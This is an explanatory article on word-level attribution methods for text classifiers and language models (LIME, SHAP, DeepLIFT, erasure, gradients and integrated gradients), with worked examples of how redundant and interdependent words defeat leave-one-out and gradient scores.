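# SHAP, DeepLIFT and LIME for text models, and the word dependencies that erasure and gradients miss

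## Background: attributing a text model's prediction to its words

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. When the input is text, the parts are usually words, and people often display the numbers as a heat map, with darker shading behind words that scored higher. Developers use attributions to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used them to find that a model that sorts questions by type used the word "charles" as a trigger for the yes-or-no category.

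Three of the best-known methods appeared in 2016 and 2017. LIME, proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many copies of a text with random groups of words deleted, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the words to those outputs. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), scores a word by a weighted average of the changes in output when that word is added to each possible subset of the other words. DeepLIFT runs a neural network on the input and on a neutral reference input, then passes the differences back from the output to the words. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described the method, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) revised it.

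Two simpler approaches are the usual points of comparison. Erasure removes part of the input and measures how the output changes. Gradient saliency uses derivatives to estimate how the output responds to small changes in the input. Both are still used; for example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies a version of each to six language models.

### From text to a score

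Before a classifier can label the film review "I hate the movie" as positive or negative, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the pieces that make up the model's fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token, but other words are split into several. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can split into "_sp" and "ending".

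The model then looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. This is a list of numbers, from a few dozen to several thousand, whose values come from training. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on these vectors. The last layer produces one unbounded number per class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

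A classifier with two classes may have only one logit and use the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, instead. In a language model, the classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and each probability is the chance that a given token comes next.

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the embeddings of the $n$ tokens and $f(x)$ the target score, the one number that the attribution explains. The attribution is a list $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Gradient methods rely on the lookup step because words are discrete, so the score has no derivative with respect to a word. An embedding can change by a small amount, so these methods differentiate the score with respect to each embedding and then combine the results for all the dimensions into one number per token.

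### Erasure and gradients

Leave-one-out is the most direct method. It removes one word, keeps all the others, and runs the model again:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

If the logit for "negative" is 3.0 for "I hate the movie" and 0.5 for "I the movie", then "hate" scores 2.5, the difference between them. Scores can also be below zero. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review phrases with sentiment labels. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In the strongly positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" scored −0.82, which means the model predicted the correct label better without it. They used such cases to find where the model went wrong, for instance on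 insults used as praise.

The simplest gradient method takes the derivative of the target score with respect to each number in a token's embedding and reports the length of the resulting vector:

$$a_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$$

This is the gradient norm. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) plotted a closely related measure, the absolute derivative for each dimension. They did this for three recurrent networks, which are models that process a sentence one word at a time. For "I hate the movie", the word "hate" stood out in all three.

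Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, dimension by dimension, and adds up the products:

$$a_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

The sign of this product can separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. The product is also a linear estimate of how much the score would change if the embedding $x_i$ were set to zero, which is one form of leave-one-out. The estimate would be exact if the score changed at a constant rate as $x_i$ shrank to zero.

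Real networks do not change at a constant rate, and integrated gradients allows for that by averaging gradients along a path. It needs a baseline $b$, a set of vectors that stand for absent words, and it moves in a straight line from there to the actual text:

$$a_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

A program approximates the integral by averaging over $m$ evenly spaced points. The dot product sums over the embedding dimensions, which is how *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) obtains one score per token. The token scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness, which lets the user check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, and they recommend raising $m$ when it doesn't. For a highly nonlinear translation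 network, they used 100 to 1,000 points.

| Method | Cost for $n$ tokens | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ forward passes | How far does the score move if this word alone goes? |
| Gradient norm | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | How strongly would the score react to a small change here? |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | How much does this word add, if the score is roughly a straight line down to zero? |
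| Integrated gradients | $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes | What is this word's share of the change from baseline to text? |

Leave-one-out needs one forward pass for the full text and one more for each token, so a review of 500 tokens needs 501 passes, though a computer can run many of them in parallel. The number of passes a gradient method needs does not depend on the length of the text.

Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and gradient times input have similar formulas. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that leave-one-out with a zero baseline equals the input times an average gradient, taken as that input grows from zero to its full value and the others stay fixed. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as all the inputs grow together, and gradient times input uses only the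 gradient at the actual text. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so with a zero baseline all three methods give identical scores. In a nonlinear model they can disagree, and Ancona and colleagues proved that none of them can then give scores that sum to the change in output for every group of words one might remove.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how much the prediction would change if the word changed slightly. The other methods measure contribution, which is how much of the prediction came from the word. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with two investments. The capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts invested. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. If the investor put \$100,000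 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the final capital is \$115,000, of which \$105,000 came from the first and \$10,000 from the second. The first investment contributed more even though the final capital is more sensitive to the second, so the two measures can correctly rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make the same distinction between sensitivity and contribution for text, but call contribution "saliency". A model can be sensitive to changes at a position whether or not the word there contributed much to the prediction. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) illustrates this with a regression example in which plain gradients gave variables with linear effects a score of about one regardless of their values, so those scores carried no information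 about individual predictions.

Li, Chen and colleagues found something similar with "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In their simplest network, the gradients were large only in the second clause. Yet the network correctly labelled the sentence very negative, and it labelled "though the plot is interesting" positive when they tested that clause separately, so the negative prediction must have come from the words with small gradients. Sensitivity can help identify the edit that would most easily change a prediction, but explaining why a review was labelled negative requires knowing each word's contribution.

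### The target score

All of these formulas require choosing what $f$ is, what counts as one unit of input, and what represents an absent unit. The choice of $f$ gets the least discussion but can greatly change the results.

For a classifier, the obvious quantity to explain is the probability of the predicted class, which Ribeiro and colleagues explain with LIME. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje prefer to explain the logit, and they justify this with a small example. Two inputs add up to a logit, $y = x_1 + x_2$, and the sigmoid turns $y$ into a probability. Both baseline inputs are zero, so the baseline probability is 0.5. With inputs of 50 and 0, the probability is practically 1, and DeepLIFT assigns the whole difference of 0.5 to the first input. With inputs of 100 and 100, the probability is still practically 1, so the two inputs split the same 0.5 and receive 0.25 each. The first input's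 score has halved even though the input has doubled. If DeepLIFT explains the logit instead, the scores are 50 and 0 in the first case and 100 and 100 in the second.

Completeness causes this problem, so integrated gradients and SHAP would split the 0.5 in the same way as DeepLIFT. In text, "hate" can therefore score lower in a long review full of complaints than in a short one with no other complaint, even if it adds just as much to the logit in both.

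Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a word that raises all the logits equally can get a high attribution score without affecting the prediction. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), GPT-2's raw logit for a target token is around −100, and a method that divides up that number explains an arbitrary offset instead of the prediction. Subtracting the average logit over all classes removes the offset. Explaining the difference between two logits also removes it, because $z_a - z_b = \log(p_a/p_b)$.

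*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues against using logits, because training compares the probabilities with the labels, which makes the logits only an intermediate step, and because the probability of one class already reflects the scores of all the others. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses logits but acknowledges that it misses parts of a model that work by suppressing an answer. The difference between the logits of the predicted class and its main rival seems the best default for a classifier, because it has no upper limit and reflects the evidence for the rival.

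Language models that write whole responses call for a score for the whole response. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sequence log-probability,

$$f(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response and $y_{<t}$ are those before position $t$. The response has to stay fixed while the prompt varies, since otherwise each altered prompt would come with a different text to score. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so tokens that the model was almost certain of still run into a ceiling. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) asks instead why the model produced one token rather than another, and subtracts the attribution for the alternative. A word that favours both equally then scores zero.

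Anyone comparing attribution methods should check that they explain the same target. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the logit for its gradient methods and the probability for erasure, so a disagreement between their results could come from the difference in method or in target.

### The units

Tokens are the default unit of attribution, but often a poor one. Miglani and colleagues consider the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Changing only "Palm" produces the name of a Florida city that does not exist, and the resulting change in the model's output may have little to do with the real city. Their software, an extension of the Captum library, lets the user treat "Palm Coast" as one unit, or tie it to "FL" so that they change together.

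A unit can be much larger. In the same paper, each unit was an example review with its sentiment label, in a prompt that ended with a favourable review for the model to judge. The target was the answer "Positive", and every example received a negative score. Surprisingly, the lowest score, −0.2751, went to "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", which was labelled "Positive". Scores for separate tokens would have made this result harder to see.

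There are two ways to score a larger unit, such as a sentence. Erasure can remove the whole sentence at once, which also saves time because a text of 40 sentences needs only 41 passes, however many tokens it has. The other way is to compute token scores and combine them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the token scores in each sentence. Averaging keeps long sentences from scoring higher just because they have more tokens, but only a sum preserves completeness. The two methods can give different scores because removing several words together can change the prediction more, or less, than their separate removals would suggest.

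*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues for scoring sentences instead of tokens because token scores are noisy. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared sentences with words on 20 conversations, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with mixed results. Sentences worked better for a method that averages the model's attention weights, which tend to concentrate on punctuation, but words were consistently better for a method called AttnTrace. With so few conversations, it is safest to conclude only that the best unit depends on the method.

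### The baseline

Calling a word the cause of an output means comparing that output with what the model would have produced without the word. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues can use a black picture as a baseline with no content, but text has no such natural blank. Leave-one-out may delete the word, set its embedding to zero or replace it with another word. Gradient times input implicitly uses a zero vector. Integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT all require the user to choose a baseline, though in different ways. The gradient norm is the only one of these methods that needs no baseline, because it measures only sensitivity.

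*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that the choice of baseline determines what an attribution measures. If "Seattle" replaces "Palm Coast" in the prompt about Dave, the score measures the effect of living in Palm Coast rather than Seattle. If a zero vector replaces "Palm Coast", the score combines the effect of naming a city at all with the model's response to a vector that may not correspond to any word.

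## Dependencies that erasure and gradients miss

Leave-one-out and gradient saliency both measure a model's behavior near the full text, with at most one word missing. Neither measures a word's effect when other words are also missing, so both can give misleading scores when words depend on each other. Some words are redundant, as in "a dull, boring film", where either adjective may be enough for a negative label. Others matter only together, as in "not bad", which is praise although neither word is praise by itself.

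### Two small functions

Two functions of two numbers show how each method fails. Each number stands for a word, and 0 means the word is absent.

Redundant words behave like a capped sum:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

Shrikumar and colleagues use this function, written as a tiny network, to illustrate saturation. The output is 0 at the baseline, (0, 0), and 1 at (1, 1). Setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both inputs a score of 0. The gradient at (1, 1) is also 0 for both, because every sum above 1 produces the same output. Integrated gradients does better, giving each input a score of 0.5. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises until both inputs reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so each input has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half.

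Leave-one-out produces these zeros when another word keeps the output up, whereas the gradient produces them wherever the output has flattened, even if only one word is responsible. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example equivalent to $f(x) = \min(1, x)$, in which the single input moves from 0 to 2. The gradient at 2 is 0, but removing the input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives the correct score of 1.

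Words that a model needs together behave like a minimum:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$$

At (3, 2) the output is 2. Removing either input lowers it to 0, so leave-one-out gives each input 2, and the scores add up to twice the output. The gradient is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, because only the smaller input limits the result. Gradient times input therefore gives 0 and 2. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because $x_2$ is the smaller input along the whole path.

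| Method | Capped sum at (1, 1) | Minimum at (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output from baseline | 1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 2 |

Leave-one-out thus misses redundant words and counts words twice when the model needs them together. Gradient times input misses the redundant words and one of the two necessary words. Integrated gradients handles the capped sum but gives nothing to $x_1$ in the minimum, even though the output would be 0 without it. (DeepLIFT also gives 0.5 each on the capped sum, and one of its two rules splits the minimum evenly.)

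Researchers disagree about whether integrated gradients is wrong about the minimum. Shrikumar and colleagues call it misleading to give the smaller input all the credit, because this hides that both inputs are relevant. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a similar case, with inputs of 1 and 3, and find it "somewhat subjective" whether the smaller input should get all the credit or half of it. For text, the objection seems stronger than the defence. A word is either present or absent, so it makes little sense to give it no credit because there was more of it than necessary. The scores are also unstable, since all the credit goes to $x_2$ at (2.1, 2) but to $x_1$ at (1.9, 2).

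The result also depends on how a network combines its inputs. If it multiplies them, $f = x_1 x_2$, integrated gradients gives each input half of the output, while leave-one-out and gradient times input give each the whole. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this double counting when one input enters a product twice. For example, a network multiplies an input of 3 by weights of 4 and 5 separately, then multiplies the results, 12 and 15, to get 180. Gradient times input gives the input a score of 360. Integrated gradients would give 180, because the gradient grows steadily from zero and its average is half its final value.

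### Redundancy in language models

Attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between positions in a text, produces a dependency much like the capped sum. Each position has an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Edin and colleagues consider three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 that carry the values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If an experimenter suppresses the score of either position that carries a 1, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output falls only if the experimenter suppresses both scores.

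The gradient vanishes in the same situation. Let $a_j$ be the attention score at position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the derivative of the output logit $z$ with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the positions with large weights contribute equally, the differences in the sum are zero, and the remaining terms are tiny because their weights are tiny. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every language model they tested. The part of a token's gradient that runs through the attention scores disappears, which makes the token seem less important than it is. The token can still have some gradient, since it also affects the output through the value that attention copies. Edin and colleagues compare the problem to a firing squad of two soldiers. Either shot would kill the prisoner, so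 preventing one soldier at a time from firing makes it seem that neither is responsible.

Whole sentences can be redundant too. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) present a method for scoring the parts of a prompt. They expect difficulty when many parts contain the same information, because the response would then change only if all of them were removed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports such a failure in a system of several cooperating language models. When each model was duplicated, the leave-one-out scores collapsed because a removed model's duplicate could still do its work.

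A response can also make part of its prompt redundant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a prompt that says someone was born in 1990 and a response that gives the birth year in one sentence and the person's age, 34, in the next. If the target score is the log-probability of the sentence about age, removing the birth year from the prompt may change the score little, because the model can still use the year in its previous sentence. Anyone who explains one sentence of a longer response should therefore also explain the sentences before it.

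Sentences that support the same answer are not always redundant. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, an answer about the weather in Antarctica depended mainly on two sentences, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. When they scored single words instead of sentences, their scores predicted the effects of removals less accurately. They suggest that stronger dependencies between words may be one reason.

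Computing leave-one-out scores faster does not solve the problem, because a redundant word's exact score is still zero. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the scores of all the tokens in a prompt with a number of model runs that doesn't grow with the prompt's length, provided that the model meets a stability condition. This makes leave-one-out practical for long prompts.

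Some researchers think zero is the right score. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* that a passage deserves credit only for information that the rest of the prompt lacks, because otherwise a repeated claim could look like several independent sources. In their example, two people tell a traveller to turn left and a third gives different directions. They want the explanation to credit mainly the first speaker, but their formula gives exact duplicates zero each, so neither person who advised turning left would get any credit. Such a score can show which passages someone could delete from a prompt one at a time, but not where the output came from. Splitting the credit between the copies would also keep repetition from inflating the total.

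### Searching for a sufficient subset

Subset erasure removes many words instead of one. It searches for the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction and treats all the others as irrelevant. Because it tests words in the absence of others, it would keep one adjective from "a dull, boring film", whereas leave-one-out would give both a score of zero.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a counting task in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* They trained a small network to read a sequence of digits and decide whether one digit, say 8, occurs more often than another, say 1. The network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted both. Yet subset erasure always kept a single digit. One 8 is enough for the answer "more 8s than 1s", because the remaining sequence has one 8 and no 1s.

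De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. Someone who already knows the answer can find digits that could be removed without changing it, but the network had to process those digits to reach that answer. Leave-one-out would fail on the same task for a different reason. If the target were the yes-or-no answer and the input had five 8s and three 1s, removing any one digit would leave the 8s in the majority, so every digit would score zero.

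De Cao and colleagues knew how the network solved the task, so they could also compare attributions with the truth. They did this for the network's internal states after a layer that filters out irrelevant digits, where the credit should be spread evenly over all the 8s and 1s. They measured the distance from this ideal with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. Exact subset erasure and integrated gradients both scored 0.27. Their own method, DiffMask, scored 0.00. It trains a small classifier to predict from the network's internal states which inputs can be masked.

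The same bias appears with real text. De Cao and colleagues gave a version of the language model BERT a passage about where two football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and asked where the Broncos had practised. The correct answer was Stanford University. Subset erasure kept essentially only those two words and discarded even the question. When "Stanford University" is the whole input, the model has nothing else to choose, so its prediction stays the same. With the full passage, the model had to tell the Broncos from the Panthers and a practice site from a hotel. DiffMask kept the question, the word "practice" and the names of the competing places.

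### Input reduction

Testing every subset of words is possible only for short texts, so researchers usually remove words step by step. Input reduction, a method from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), removes the least important word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. Feng and colleagues defined importance as the leave-one-out change in probability and estimated it with gradient times input, which picked the same words for removal as the exact calculation. Each step uses leave-one-out, but the whole procedure approximates subset erasure.

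They tried this on three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about an image, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, to about two words on average. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People found the remaining words nearly useless. On the passage questions, their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 81 to 32. When choosing between a reduced text and one of the same length with words removed at random, they picked each almost equally often.

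Feng and colleagues also used the question about the Broncos, with an older model. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, the question no longer identified the team, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. The researchers argue that the model is at fault, not the attribution, because a low score for "Broncos" correctly shows that the model made little use of the team's name. Leave-one-out can reveal this problem because it appears after one removal, but it would miss a similar problem that appears only after several.

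The scores also changed a lot as words were removed. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although only one other word had been removed in between. A leave-one-out heat map is therefore valid only for the text with every other word present, and its ranking can't be used to delete several words in turn, starting from the least important.

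Hindsight bias may explain the strange words left after reduction, but Feng and colleagues also suggest that models are overconfident about texts unlike their training data. To test this, they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts. The average length of reduced questions about a passage rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. The increase was less than one word on the other two tasks. Overconfidence therefore explains part of the effect, and it is a risk for any method that removes many words at once.

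Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used a similar search in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* to shorten a worked example in a prompt for six language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Their program deletes pieces of the example, large ones first, and keeps a deletion only if the model's output still expresses the same logical constraints. It removed 65% of the characters on average, ranging from 38% to 87%. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that the surviving identifiers and logical expressions are the "causal core" of the example.

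That claim goes further than the evidence allows. The search stops when it can't remove any single remaining piece, but other subsets may also be sufficient. If the prompt contained an instruction twice, the program would delete one copy, and the search order would determine which. The remaining text also varied with the randomness setting. At one setting, Qwen-2.5-32B needed only 30% of the example, and none of the other five models could produce usable output from that 30%. At another, it needed 44%, and all the other models could use what remained. The experiment shows that one prompt had a lot of redundant text, but not that the models ignored that text when it was there.

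### Knowledge already in the model

A prompt can also repeat what a model learned in training. If a user supplies an article with a sentence that states the capital of France and then asks for the capital, the model would probably answer "Paris" even without that sentence. Removing it has almost no effect, so it scores close to zero even though it contains the answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by controlling what the models knew. They trained a copy of each of three open language models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then compared the originals with the copies on multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by six passages. Three passages came from the training documents and three were based on documents the copies had not seen. Four attribution methods, including one that approximates leave-one-out,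 scored the passages.

The extra training changed the scores substantially. Agreement between the rankings for the original and the trained copy was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks. Identical rankings would get 1, and two random rankings of six passages would get about 0.3. For the three methods that rely on the probability of the response, the scores also shifted downward. Trinh and colleagues then tried to use the scores to tell which passages the copies had already learned. Their best result was 52% correct, where guessing gives 50%.

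Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful, since a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows its contents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the opposite view. Their scores are meant to identify what caused the response, so a passage that the model did not rely on should score low, however well it supports the answer. The rankings alone cannot show whether the methods are unfaithful, because training may have changed which passages the model uses. The result on telling the sources apart has a clearer practical consequence, because users cannot tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant or the model already knew its contents.

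Redundancy between a passage and the model's stored knowledge is harder to deal with than repetition within a prompt, because editing the text cannot remove what the model has learned. In the capped sum, let $x_1$ be the passage and $x_2$ the stored knowledge, fixed at 1. Then $f(1, 1) - f(0, 1) = 0$, so there is no change in output for any method to divide. Integrated gradients also gives $x_1$ zero, because its path can no longer start from a point where $x_2$ is absent. A user can detect the problem by running the model without any of the supplied passages. If the probability of the response hardly falls, low scores for the passages are not evidence that they are irrelevant.

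### Measuring effects when other words are absent

Erasure and gradients miss dependencies within the text because they don't measure a word's effect when other words are also absent. In the capped sum at (1, 1), adding $x_1$ raises the output by 1 if $x_2$ is absent but has no effect if $x_2$ is present. In the minimum at (3, 2), adding $x_1$ has no effect if $x_2$ is absent but raises the output by 2 if $x_2$ is present. Leave-one-out measures only the effect with $x_2$ present. Averaging the two effects gives each input a score of 0.5 in the capped sum and 1 in the minimum, and the scores for each function add up to its full change in output.

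Testing every combination of words is difficult because a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, which is more than a million for 20 words. In practice, LIME and SHAP run the model on only a sample of them.

Anyone with leave-one-out scores can check for dependencies by running the model once more, on the baseline. If every word acted independently, the scores would add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. In the capped sum they add up to 0 instead of 1, which points to redundancy, and in the minimum they add up to 4 instead of 2, which points to words that the model needs together. A mismatch proves that there are dependencies, but they can also exist without one, because redundancy in one part of a long text can cancel double counting in another. When passages seem to repeat each other, the most direct test is to remove them together and compare the drop in the model's output with the drops from removing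 each alone.

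## LIME: fitting a linear model to altered copies of the text

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", can pick up effects that leave-one-out misses, because many of its altered copies of a text lack several words at once. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any classifier, even one whose internals the user can't inspect.

### The algorithm

Suppose a text has $d$ distinct words. A list $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ describes each altered copy, with $z_i = 1$ if the copy contains word $i$ and $z_i = 0$ if it doesn't. The method of Ribeiro and colleagues has five steps:

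1. Pick a random number of words, choose that many words at random, and delete them. Do this $N$ times.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the target score, usually the probability of one class.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original text.
4. Choose $K$ words with Lasso, a type of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.
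5. Fit a weighted sum of those $K$ words to the recorded scores by least squares. The coefficients are the attributions.

The whole procedure approximately solves one problem:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i\Big)^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero } w_i$$

Here $f(z)$ is the target score for a copy, $\pi(z)$ is the copy's weight and $w_i$ is the attribution for word $i$. Finding the exact solution would require comparing every possible set of $K$ words, so LIME uses Lasso to select the words instead.

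The weights come from a function called the proximity kernel:

$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For text, $D$ is the cosine distance between $z$ and a list of ones. If $s$ of the $d$ words are missing, $D = 1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$, so the weight depends only on the share of words deleted. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the standard software, which uses $\sigma^2 = 2\nu^2$ with a width $\nu$ of 0.25. With this width, a copy missing half its words counts about half as much as the original, and a copy missing 90% of them counts about 2% as much.

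| Setting | Common choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies, $N$ | 5,000 | More copies reduce random variation but take longer |
| Kernel width, $\nu$ | 0.25 | A wider kernel gives more weight to copies that lack many words |
| Number of words, $K$ | 6 to 10 | Words outside the selection get no score |
| Target score | Probability of one class | Each class has its own explanation |
| Stand-in for absent words | Deletion | Replacing words instead can change the scores |

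The software also deletes all occurrences of a word at once. The two uses of "not" in "not bad, and not dull" therefore share one score, although they negate different adjectives.

Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies. A large neural network takes longer because it needs a forward pass for every copy. For a review of 500 tokens, 5,000 copies require about ten times as many passes as leave-one-out.

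### Three redundant words

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "dull", "boring" or "tedious", and 0 otherwise. For a text made up of those three words, deleting words gives eight copies, including the full text and the empty one. Leave-one-out scores every word 0, because the output stays at 1 when any one word is deleted.

If LIME uses all eight copies and weights them equally, each word's score is the average output with the word present minus the average output with it absent. The output is always 1 when "dull" is present and averages 3/4 when it is absent, because it is 1 in three of those four copies. Each word therefore scores 1/4, and the constant $w_0$ is 1/2.

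| Words present | Copies | Model's output | LIME's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

These scores show that all three words matter, but they lack completeness because they add up to 0.75, while the output rises by 1 from the empty text to the full one. The fitted formula also predicts an impossible 1.25 for the full text, because a straight line can't level off after the first word.

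As the kernel narrows, only the full text and the copies missing a single word keep much weight. A weighted sum can match the model's outputs on those copies exactly, and its coefficients are then the leave-one-out scores, which are all 0. The default width is already narrow enough to cause this problem here, giving the empty text a weight of about 0.0003 and each word a score below 0.01.

The default works better in a long text, where a copy can lose all three words and still keep most of the others. According to Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for LIME's scores, each of the three words would then score about 0.17, compared with 0.30 if all copies had equal weight. The kernel thus controls how much of a dependency LIME can detect, and the same width has different effects in short and long texts. (One particular kernel makes the fit return Shapley values, the averages that SHAP uses, which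 do satisfy completeness.)

### What LIME's scores converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the values that LIME's scores approach as the number of copies grows. With a wide kernel and a long text, the score for word $j$ is, up to a constant factor, approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ present}]$$

LIME gives a word a high score if the model's average output over the copies that contain it is well above the typical average for other words. The score therefore averages over many contexts, unlike a leave-one-out score.

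One of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples contains both types of dependency. A model outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". When all three words are present, leave-one-out gives each a score of 0 because the output stays at 1 whichever one is removed. With a wide kernel and a long review, their exact formula gives "food" about 0.7 and each of the other two about 0.2. This ranking makes sense because "food" can produce the output alone. They ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, and the scores closely matched their theory.

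For linear models, LIME gives each word a score about 1.36 times its true contribution, which is its coefficient multiplied by its TF-IDF value. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. The scores are too high because the software rescales the TF-IDF values for each altered copy, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. LIME therefore ranks the words correctly but overstates their contributions by about a third, even though each word has its own coefficient in a linear model.

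The theory is less helpful for choosing the settings. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores converge as the number of copies grows, but their bound contains the factor $d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$. At the default width the exponent is 160, so the bound is too loose to show whether 5,000 copies are enough. They also know of no principled way to choose the width. In one of their documents, the score for "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

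### The original evidence

Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of the test posts correctly. But for one post, LIME showed that the prediction relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

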